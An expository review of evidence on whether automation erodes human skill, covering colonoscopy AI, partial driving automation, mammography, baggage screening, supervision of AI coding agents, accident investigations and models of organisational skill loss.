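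Among the four doctors who used the software most of the time, ADR rose from 29.0% to 41.9%, but the later figure combines aided and unaided examinations. If they used the software for three quarters of their patients, an overall ADR of about 42% could mean 46% with it and an unchanged 29% without it. It could also mean 50% with it and 18% without it, which would be a severe loss of unaided detection. Both possibilities fit the data. The two doctors who always used the software had no later unaided examinations to measure, and the one who never used it did only 31 colonoscopies in the whole study. The median procedure time also rose from 18 to 23 minutes after the software arrived, either because doctors looked harder or because they had more growths to remove.

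The US Veterans Health Administration ran a much stronger study, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that 42 facilities received the software under a randomised rollout and 97 did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. But the researchers had no record of which examinations used the software. About three quarters of the endoscopists who answered a survey reported using it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations, so most of the later results probably come from examinations done with it. The first author, Jason Dominitz, says deskilling is still an open question, and a quarter of the doctors surveyed worried about relying on the software too much.

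Better records would not fully solve the problem, because doctors choose when to leave the software off. If they do so mainly for patients who seem unlikely to have growths, their unaided ADR will be low even if their skill hasn't changed.

The Veterans data do help test another suggestion by Budzyń and colleagues, that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors doing the unaided examinations have often been using AI on other patients and may have got worse. Zhou objects that this depends on how each trial was set up. In the Veterans study, the comparison doctors worked at facilities that had not received the software, so it could hardly have weakened their searching, yet the facilities with it were still almost five points ahead. Weakened comparison groups therefore cannot explain all of the benefit. The benefit is smaller than the eight points in the pooled trials, but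 the studies differ in so many ways that the gap is weak evidence about deskilling.

### Taking the software away

The newest comparable study is a Norwegian one, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). In it, 13 endoscopists worked without the software, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Instead of ADR, the researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

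| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected some of the benefit to last, but it didn't. The 36.3% looks like an improvement only because doctors with low rates did few examinations in the last phase. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the difference almost disappeared. Neither group had become significantly worse. Of the 13 doctors, six found less at the end than at the start, five found more and two stayed the same.

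The Norwegian study is a stronger test than the Polish study of whether disuse weakens skill. Over several months, the experienced Norwegian doctors each did about 180 examinations with the software on, whereas the Polish doctors kept alternating between examinations with and without it. If lack of unaided practice were the problem, the Norwegian doctors' skill should have declined more.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear might persist while doctors still use AI regularly and fade soon after they stop. This explanation fits the evidence fairly well, and a habit that fades within weeks of normal work is not a lost perceptual skill. But the Norwegian figures are averaged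 over about 170 examinations per experienced doctor after AI use ended, so they could hide poor performance in the first 20 if the doctors relearned quickly.

The Norwegian study might have missed a loss for other reasons. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have largely ignored it and had little reason to change how they searched. The study also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, while the Polish loss seems to have been mainly among smaller growths. And because no pathologist had to confirm the polyps, harmless ones counted too, so a doctor who searched less well could have kept the same score by removing more doubtful growths.

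The two results may conflict less than the headlines suggest. The true odds ratio could plausibly lie between 0.76 and 1.12 for the experienced Norwegians, and between 0.53 and 0.89 for the Polish doctors. A modest loss, with an odds ratio of about 0.8, would fit both. The results would also fit no effect in Norway and a real one in Poland, which the different software, patients and schedules could explain.

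The reply from Okumura's team also cites a 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which reported that trainees who started with the software did better in their later colonoscopies. That study concerns how beginners acquire the skill and doesn't show whether experts keep it. Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without the aid, in random order. None seems to have appeared. The Norwegian doctors all went through the phases in the same order, so gradual improvement during the study could have cancelled out a loss caused by the software.

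## Drivers, radiologists, baggage screeners and accident investigations

Studies of drivers, radiologists and baggage screeners mostly describe how people behave while an aid is running, and few test the same people again with it off. Drivers who borrow a partly automated car increasingly do other things while driving over the following weeks, but some of that increase also appears when the automation is off. The little evidence on unaided performance is mildly reassuring. Drivers responded to a simple test signal as quickly after six to eight weeks with partial automation as they had before. US radiologists found at least as many cancers without a computer's marks as with them.

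### A month with partial automation

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab have lent such cars to volunteers for a month and filmed them. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) gave the first results, which IIHS later corrected because analysts had made errors in coding the video. In the corrected data, ten drivers of a Volvo S90 were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with its Pilot Assist system as at the beginning.

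In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) went back to those ten drivers (group A) and added 19 more, who borrowed the same two cars after software updates. Analysts measured the share of time drivers spent on tasks that need the eyes and a hand, such as holding a phone, eating or grooming. The figures are for motorway driving.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
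|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B. But these drivers were unusually careful with it at first, and group A ended up only slightly more distracted than in manual driving, a difference that could be due to chance. Group B's rise looks worse, but it is based on about 36 minutes of driving by ten people. They were distracted for about nine of those minutes, nearly always by things like eating and grooming.

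Group C's drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They used the system far more than drivers in the other groups, and their training had emphasized its benefits more. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan said the team couldn't be sure that the software changes explained the differences between groups.

Group A also took both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, up from 0.5% in the first. In the later analysis, the odds of this rose a little under tenfold from the first fortnight to the second. The IIHS correction says it was 17 times as likely as at the beginning, but in the later analysis 17 is the ratio of the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds in manual driving.

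The manual columns are the most relevant to lasting effects. Groups A and C became significantly more distracted even when they drove without automation. A habit they picked up with Pilot Assist may have carried over, or they may have stopped taking the extra care they first took in a borrowed car full of cameras. Every driver had the automation, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

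### Learning how long the car will wait

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation while they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot checks for small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detects none, it shows a silent alert, then adds sounds, and finally slows the car and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

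The drivers learned this sequence quickly. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage alerts rose from about 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that escalated past the first stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers were letting go of the wheel more often and responding before the car did anything unpleasant. After an alert stopped, they also took their hands off again about a second sooner. Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12.

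The researchers coded where drivers looked from ten seconds before an alert until ten seconds after it. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers spent looking down or over their shoulders rose by 9 percentage points between weeks one and four. But the share spent looking at the car's central display fell by 8 points, so they watched the road almost as much as before. The share spent on tasks unrelated to driving rose by 9 points, and the share with no hands on the wheel rose by 33.

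These figures describe drivers' behaviour only when the aid was on and the car had flagged a possible problem. These flags were often wrong. In about half of the first-stage cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel beforehand but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to register. An increase in alerts is therefore a rough guide to attention, and the study has no data on whether drivers missed anything on the road.

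### A better comparison with manual driving

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) dealt with a weakness in this kind of research, which is that drivers choose when to use automation. They tend to switch it off in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks, when people also put their phones down. Comparing minutes of automated and manual driving will therefore make automation look distracting even if it has no effect.

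The Utah team lent each of 30 commuters one of five car models for six to eight weeks. Analysts coded two days of driving a week, one when drivers could use the automation as they liked and one when they were supposed to leave it off. When drivers had a choice, they used the automation more than 70% of the time, and they multitasked more with it on than off. But they multitasked about as much on the days without automation as they did with it on. The main exception was listening to the radio, which was more common with the automation on than in manual driving on either kind of day.

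Secondary tasks, including texting, became more common week by week with and without automation. Strayer and colleagues conclude that the increase may not be a direct result of relying on the system. (One of their tables marks the combined effect of automation and time on all secondary tasks as significant, with a probability of 0.03. The test statistic beside it, 1.18, implies about 0.3, so this is probably a misprint.)

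That conclusion is reasonable, but several weeks of automation might also teach people to look away from the road more on days without it, which would make the two lines rise together, as they did here. Ruling this out would have required another group to drive the same cars for the same weeks without automation. The result is evidence against complacency, which should appear only while the aid is on, but it doesn't rule out a change of habit. The system's warnings about loose hands on the wheel or eyes off the road also became more frequent over the weeks, which suggests that drivers were supervising it less closely.

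### Responses with the automation off

None of these studies tested whether drivers had become worse at spotting hazards. Strayer and colleagues came closest by testing the same 30 people before and after the weeks of commuting, both with the automation on and with it off. Every few seconds a device on the driver's forearm vibrated, and the driver pressed a button. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

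| Road | Automation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight motorway | Off | 431 | 419 |
| Straight motorway | On | 476 | 439 |
| Winding mountain motorway | Off | 435 | 434 |
| Winding mountain motorway | On | 483 | 479 |

After several weeks of using partial automation, drivers were no slower to respond to vibrations with it off than they had been before, and they missed slightly fewer of them. This test might have shown a decline if the automation had made them generally sluggish or inattentive.

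A vibration on the arm is a poor substitute for a road hazard such as a child stepping off a kerb. Drivers can feel it wherever they are looking, and it comes every three to five seconds, so it doesn't test visual search or the patience to wait for something rare. Researchers normally use the task to measure how much attention driving leaves free, so a quick response can mean that the driver is paying less attention to the road. Strayer and colleagues interpret the improvement seen when drivers used automation on the straight motorway this way. The improvement could also mean that supervising the car had become easier with practice. Recordings of the drivers' brain activity showed no effect of either automation or experience.

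*Bears in our midst* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) tested whether drivers noticed something unusual on the road. Participants drove a Mercedes for an hour, some with partial automation and some without, while another car with an oversized pink teddy bear on the back overtook them three times. The researchers then asked what they remembered. Among people who already knew such systems, those with the automation on remembered the bear better than those with it off, but the reverse was true among people new to the systems.

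This suggests that experience can help people use the attention that automation frees, roughly as the designers of flight management computers hoped pilots would. But this was one drive, and people who choose cars with automation may differ from people who don't. *Bears in Our Midst* had only 31 volunteers, which would put around eight in each combination of experience and automation. Its memory test also doesn't quite measure detection, because a driver can see a teddy bear and forget it within the hour. The study offers little evidence on whether years of automation weaken unaided driving, since the experienced volunteers took the test once and had no earlier score.

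### Radiologists with and without computer marks

The largest field comparison comes from mammography. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) used records of about 626,000 screening mammograms that 271 US radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists had computer-aided detection for about four fifths of the mammograms.

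| | With computer marks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |

These records include both misses and false alarms, so they give a rough d′ of about 2.4 with the software's marks and 2.5 without them. As a group, radiologists told cancer from healthy tissue almost equally well with and without the software. But the two figures come from different radiologists, and clinics that buy the software may employ better or worse readers than clinics that don't.

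Lehman and colleagues therefore also compared the same 107 radiologists' readings with and without the software. The radiologists' odds of finding a cancer with the software were about half their odds without it (odds ratio 0.53). At that ratio, a radiologist who found 87% of cancers without the software would find about 78% with it. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure with the software could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to just under 87%. The result agrees with the earlier reading experiment, in which radiologists using the software missed more of the cancers it had left unmarked.

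The better results without marks again suggest automation bias. But they don't rule out a lasting loss of skill, because Lehman and colleagues compared readings with and without the software, not readings before and after years of using it. A radiologist's unaided result could have dropped from 92% to 87% and still been better than the result with marks. No one assigned the mammograms at random, either, and radiologists may have used the software at one clinic but not at another with different patients.

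The software used from 2003 to 2009 was also much weaker than current AI, so radiologists had good reason to keep searching for themselves. The result from that period may not apply to a clinic that has used modern AI for several years.

### Baggage screeners over an hour

Many airports have excellent data on unaided detection because they routinely insert stored pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Researchers have mostly used these data to study how long screeners can work without a break, rather than whether an automated detector changes their skill.

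European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes. For a study lasting about four months, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, randomly assigned screeners at one international airport to keep to that limit or to work for up to an hour. The analysis covered 22 screeners with the longer limit and 19 with the 20-minute limit. Longer sessions lowered the share of planted threats that screeners caught, but only when bags were coming through quickly. At any pace, screeners spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags for a manual search as the session went on.

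Buser and colleagues may be right to suggest that the 20-minute rule is too strict, but their design makes long sessions look somewhat safer than they are. Screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and the average long session lasted only 35 minutes. The data from the last 15 minutes therefore come mainly from people who still felt fine.

Screeners in the longer sessions also caught more planted threats as the months went by, while those in the control group did not. The first group looked at about 13,000 images each, and the control group at about 8,000. Extra practice may have helped, which would be some evidence that experienced screeners' detection still depends on how much they search. But the screeners in the first group also sent more bags for a search as time passed, so part of the improvement could be a looser criterion. (The control group's searches rose too, without any more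 hits, so this can't be the whole story.)

Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 images with planted threats, screened by 1,482 people at a European airport over two years. Screeners caught slightly fewer threats later in a session, especially when they were busy, and slightly more in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. For a screener who catches 90% of threats, a typical difference in time on task would lower the rate by about 0.2 percentage points, and moving to the quiet room would raise it by about 0.9. The differences between individual screeners were much larger.

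The airport's system did not record false alarms, so it is unclear whether the small drop came from a change in sensitivity or in the criterion. Still, these results make tiredness an unlikely explanation for a large fall in detection when a detector is off. If screeners caught 90% of threats one March and 75% the next, after a year of alarm-only work, tiredness from a 20-minute session could hardly explain the difference.

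Two years is long enough for a skill to fade. An airport that introduced automated explosives detection halfway through such a period could compare the same screeners' unaided hit rates before and after, but neither of these studies did so. Planted threats complicate the comparison because they come with immediate feedback and therefore also train screeners, so inserting many of them may preserve the skill whose decline the airport wants to measure.

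### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and running a program, and may ask a person to approve its actions. This approval is a kind of watchkeeping, since most requests are harmless but a few could delete files or leak data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that approving requests erodes the skills needed to do it well. Users who get one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading the requests closely. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

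Usage data suggest that people change how they supervise with experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for several hundred sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

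Experienced users therefore seem to stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead. This may be better supervision than clicking "yes" two hundred times a day, but it may also make them more likely to miss a harmful action that looks ordinary. The interruptions don't show whether supervision improved, because people interrupt for many reasons, including changing their minds about what they want. People who stick with a tool for hundreds of sessions may also have trusted it more from the start, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

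All of this describes behaviour with the aid on. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that skills atrophy, which is plausible for programmers who hardly write or read code any more. But a programmer who doesn't read a request may still be able to judge it. One who has lost track of what the agent is doing may need only half an hour with the code to catch up, like a plant operator at the start of a shift. To show that skill had been lost, a researcher would have to give experienced supervisors code to review with plenty of time and no agent, and find that they missed faults they used to catch.

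### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Accident reports describe watchkeepers who had worked with automation for longer than most experiments last, in situations where missing a problem had real consequences. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

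The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to a cable that came loose from the satellite navigation antenna soon after departure. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. It gave a brief audible alarm and showed small letters on its display, but nobody noticed. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position for more than 34 hours.

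The officers checked the ship's position regularly, but they took it from the same faulty source. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge could have shown them the error. As the ship approached the coast, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected a buoy and assumed it was that buoy, but it was a different one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the satellite display showed the ship on course. Lookouts then reported lights that did not belong on the planned route, and later white water ahead, but the second officer did not change course.

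The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated navigation, together with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. Those findings are about how the officers used the equipment. Like the pilots who didn't look at a second altimeter, they had another source of information and did not use it. The accident fits two explanations. The second officer may have been able to fix the ship's position by hand if someone had told him that the satellite signal was gone, or years of reading the position off a screen may have left him slow to see that lights in the wrong place meant the ship was off course.

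### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

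The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

This looks like a clear lapse, since nobody can see a pedestrian while watching a phone. For the same reason, the crash can't be used to judge the operator's ability to detect pedestrians. That ability might have been as good as ever, or much worse after months in a car that usually braked by itself. The NTSB's conclusion about an attentive operator depends on the operator having normal skill, which the investigators had no way of testing on that night.

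A single accident can't show whether lost skill or wandering attention caused the miss, even when the watchkeeper was looking the right way. Suppose operators miss 10% of dangerous events because their attention has wandered, and lost skill causes them to miss another 5%. Two thirds of the resulting accidents would then have happened without any loss of skill, but in either case an investigator may find just that the person did not react in time. The investigator usually has no record of the person's false alarms and no earlier test of their performance without the automation.

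Accident investigators also see only the failures. Reagan said in 2020 that driver disengagement was a major factor in all the fatal crashes with partial automation whose investigations the IIHS researchers had seen. That is a good reason to make cars monitor their drivers. But researchers also need to know how often drivers look away and nothing happens before they can tell how dangerous disengagement is. To find out whether automation has weakened drivers' skill, they need to test drivers who are looking at the road.

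## How organisations lose the ability to check

An organisation can lose the ability to check its automated systems even if nobody is careless. While a system works well, practising without it takes time and seems to achieve little, so managers cut the practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulated organisations with automated checkers of different quality, and the one with the best checker caught the fewest errors when its checker failed. The closest real case is an accounting firm that dropped software after seven years and found its staff could no longer do the work themselves.

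### How the loss builds up

Suppose an airport has 100 screeners who search every bag by eye, and it buys a detector that catches nearly every threat. The screeners still search every bag at first. After some months, their manager notices that they hardly ever find a threat the detector missed, and that the queue would move faster if they looked only at bags that set off the alarm. An hour of unaided searching costs the same as before but now prevents far fewer misses, so the manager cuts it.

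Experienced screeners also retire or move to other jobs, and their replacements train on bags with alarms because those are the bags they will see. If ten of the 100 leave each year, after four years about a third of the team will never have worked without the detector. The airport will have lost some of its ability to search even if no individual screener has forgotten anything.

The airport counts the threats that the team and the detector catch together. That number has gone up, so it doesn't show the team's loss of skill. The manager finds out how well the team can search only when the detector breaks down.

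### A better checker and a weaker fallback

Gan and Gan turned this argument into a mathematical model in which people and an automated checker look for the same errors. The model measures each contribution as d′ squared, because the squares add when the two sources of evidence are independent. A person with a d′ of 1.5 and a checker with a d′ of 4 would have a combined d′ of √(2.25 + 16), or about 4.3.

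In the simulation, staff lose 15% of their specialist skill each period. The organisation can restore it through routine practice or training, both of which cost money. It chooses how much to restore by minimising its total costs over time, including the harm from errors it misses. The table shows three organisations after a long run without a failure. They differ only in their checker, and all three checkers have a false-alarm rate of 5%.

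| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught with checker | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures are simulated from inputs Gan and Gan chose for illustration. With a better checker, detection is 99.3% rather than 86.8% while the checker works, but 21.5% rather than 75.0% when it first fails. People with no specialist training would catch about 13%. The organisation starts rebuilding skill immediately, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

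The fallback weakens because extra skill is worth less when the checker is already good. For staff with the skill level in the bottom row, by the model's formula, one more unit of skill would raise the share of errors caught by about 10 percentage points alongside the weak checker, but by only 0.2 points alongside the strong one. The same unit would add almost 16 points during a failure, but a working checker fails in only 3% of periods.

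The organisation in the model lets its checking skill fade because keeping it would cost more, not because it is complacent. It knows how fast skill fades and how often the checker fails, and it pays for all the harm from missed errors. Over good and bad periods together, an organisation with a strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one with a weak checker. During failures, however, the organisation with the strong checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. Whether the lower average justifies the higher miss rate during failures depends on how much harm an error would do then.

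In the simulation, if the organisation with the strong checker always had to be able to catch at least half of errors without it, its costs would rise by only about 15% and would still be well below those of the organisation with the medium checker. But organisations often don't pay for all the harm they cause. An organisation with the medium checker that pays for only 30% of the harm would catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% if it paid for all of it.

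Staff can also make up for some lost skill by changing their criterion. If the organisation with the strong checker accepted false alarms on 20% of harmless cases instead of 5%, it would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%. An airport could do this by searching more bags by hand, but this would cause long queues.

The simulated checker is down 20% of the time, in failures that last about eight periods on average. Most organisations would not tolerate that. If failures were rarer, skill would be worth even less to the organisation, which should then keep even less of it. The result also depends on the assumption that people and the checker can replace each other. Some tools instead make expert judgement more valuable, and an organisation that bought one might train its staff more.

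Gan and Gan also assume in their model that skill fades without practice, which is the point in dispute. Their closest evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study, whose limits they acknowledge. They don't cite the Japanese or Norwegian studies, in which unaided detection did not decline.

### How much skill to keep in reserve

Retraining people after a failure takes time to work, so an organisation needs spare skill to cover the wait. Gan and Gan calculate how much. Suppose staff need a capability of 1 to catch enough errors, they lose 10% of their remaining capability each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. If they start at 1, their capability falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training helps. To still have 1 at the end of the wait, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. The exponent is three because staff lose skill three times between the first and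 fourth periods of the failure.

Under the simulation's assumptions, staff who must catch 90% of errors throughout the wait would need to catch about 96% at the start, so this reserve is only about six percentage points. If they started at 90%, they would catch about 81% by the fourth period.

The staff would need to start with about 3.2 if training took twelve periods to take effect, compared with 1.37 if it took four. People already in training reduce this starting requirement. If a class due to finish after one period adds 0.2, the requirement in the four-period example falls to about 1.15.

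At a hypothetical loss of 10% per period, half the skill would be gone after six or seven periods. At Tatel and Ackerman's average rate for accuracy in procedural skills, each period would last roughly a month.

The calculation also assumes that staff don't improve by doing the work during the failure. This is probably too pessimistic for experienced people, who relearn quickly, as the US Army's mine-detector operators did after a refresher. For recruits who have always worked with the checker, four months may be too short.

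### An accounting firm without its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. One of its harder jobs was tracking how clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lost value. Tax and accounting rules treat these losses differently, and the differences build up over years. In 2008 the firm began using software that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports. The software was so accurate that the tax agency almost stopped asking questions.

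The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they began submitting them without examining them. When the agency asked about something, one accountant pasted in the software's explanation. The software could show how it had processed the data, but the accountants rarely looked. The firm tried to preserve their knowledge by appointing one "key user" to attend outside courses and teach the others. But it didn't test what the accountants knew, and one recalled not paying attention during the sessions.

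In 2015 the firm's managers wanted fewer separate systems, so they decided to replace the software with a general accounting system that lacked these functions. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency noticed figures that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of rules, because the accountants hadn't known that the old software did this for them.

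The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to trace the error. It then made training compulsory and told the accountants to write manuals, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss to complacency among both accountants and managers. Accountants who trusted the software paid less attention to the task, so they found it harder to do by hand. Because results were good, managers had no reason to enforce training. The team leader said nobody had recognised the danger while the software was in use.

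This differs from Gan and Gan's model, in which the organisation foresees the loss and accepts it. A test of unaided work would probably have alarmed the accounting firm's managers, who hadn't realised how much their staff relied on the software. An organisation that has already weighed and accepted the risk would learn nothing new from such a test, and would need a rule or a larger share of the damages to change its mind.

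The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, beginning in late 2016, after the software was gone. Nobody had tested the accountants before it arrived. Two of them had joined the team around the time the software was introduced, so part of what looks like lost skill is skill they never fully acquired. The researchers focused on the firm because they happened to find the problem there, so the case can't show how common such losses are.

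### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

Economists have studied organisational forgetting for decades, mostly in factories. A factory usually becomes more efficient as it makes more of a product, but if it also forgets, production from years ago should help it less than recent production. Argote, Beckman and Epple tested this in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), using records from US shipyards in the Second World War. They found that knowledge from production faded rapidly, so the total number of ships a yard had built greatly overstated how much of its learning remained.

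Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to original records in the US National Archives and found that forgetting in the wartime yards was much slower than previously estimated.

Research on aircraft factories has raised similar doubts. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by the economists Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski on the cost of building two airliners, the MD-80 and the Lockheed L-1011. Costs rose slightly around strikes, then quickly returned to normal. Once the economists allowed for strikes and parts shortages, forgetting explained much less of the rise in costs that earlier researchers had blamed on it. Two of the economists had worked for the MD-80's manufacturer and had detailed data on its shortages, but they had to use an indirect measure for the L-1011.

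Strikes are an imperfect test, because supervisors and managers stayed at work and retained much of the factory's knowledge. An organisation that loses its experts permanently, as the accounting firm lost its key user, could lose far more knowledge. The dispute is still a useful warning that a factory's costs can rise for reasons other than lost knowledge, just as an adenoma detection rate can fall because the patients have changed. The shipyard figures measure how efficiently people built things, so they don't show how fast an organisation loses the ability to spot errors.

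### Paying to keep workers involved

Some firms might deliberately give people work that a machine does better. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models such a firm. Each task given to a worker lowers today's output, but the worker learns from it and can take over when the AI fails. If workers can't change jobs, the firm gives the most tasks to its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and are the cheapest to train to a useful level.

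Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI system's capability (how well it performs when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). Greater reliability reduces the need for a human fallback, but greater capability alone does not, because the AI still fails just as often. But in Gan and Gan's model, a more capable checker is enough to weaken the fallback, because people also help to catch errors while the checker works.

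Either assumption can be right, depending on the job. Gan and Gan's fits a screener who searches every bag alongside a detector. Singh's fits alarm-only screening better, because the ability to search bags without an alarm then matters only when the detector is off.

The pattern can reverse when workers are free to leave. If firms can't outbid each other on pay, they may compete by offering jobs that build valuable skills. They then have a reason to involve their more skilled workers most, because extra skill is worth more to those workers in the labour market. This seems more plausible for programmers than for people whose skill only one local employer needs.

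Paying people to stay alert can also become too expensive. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the cost of motivating vigilance rises so steeply as AI becomes more reliable that a firm may prefer a less reliable system. To see why the cost might rise, suppose a careful check takes a reviewer one dollar's worth of effort, and the firm pays only for errors caught. To make checking worthwhile, the reward per error must be at least $100 if one case in 100 contains an error, and at least $10,000 if one in 10,000 does.

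### Advice to fly by hand

Aviation regulators noticed the problem long before AI reached most workplaces. In a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, the US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines that an analysis of flights had found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged but did not require airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low.

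Three years after its alert, the FAA hadn't checked whether manual flying had increased, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Auditors visited nine randomly chosen US airlines and found that only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

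Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Tests didn't necessarily measure how well pilots flew by hand, either. A pilot who conducted official evaluations told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

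The audit also found that only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, and FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it beyond listening to what pilots called out. The auditors pointed to better measures, such as whether a pilot notices a change in the autopilot's settings or a drift from the planned path. They recommended that the FAA develop measures that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots. The agency agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected using such measures as a basis for training.

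The auditors were less careful with the research. They repeated the claim that Casner's pilots sometimes struggled to recognise instrument failures, but the pilots' trouble came after they had noticed the failures.

A 2013 FAA rule required airlines to train and evaluate pilots on manually flown departures and arrivals, among other manoeuvres, by 2019. But for ordinary flights, the FAA still relied on persuasion. Werfelman (2017) reported in *Maintaining Manual Skills* that the FAA had again urged airlines, in a new alert, to encourage manual flying.

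Europe has also stuck to recommendations. According to EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, some airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. The bulletin advises airlines to use flight data to track how manual flying affects precision. These data would give airlines the records that the US auditors found missing, but collecting them could make pilots who worry about alerts even less willing to fly by hand.

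### Minimum shifts for reactor operators

US nuclear regulators require reactor operators to keep practising. Gan and Gan report that a licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and practises specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

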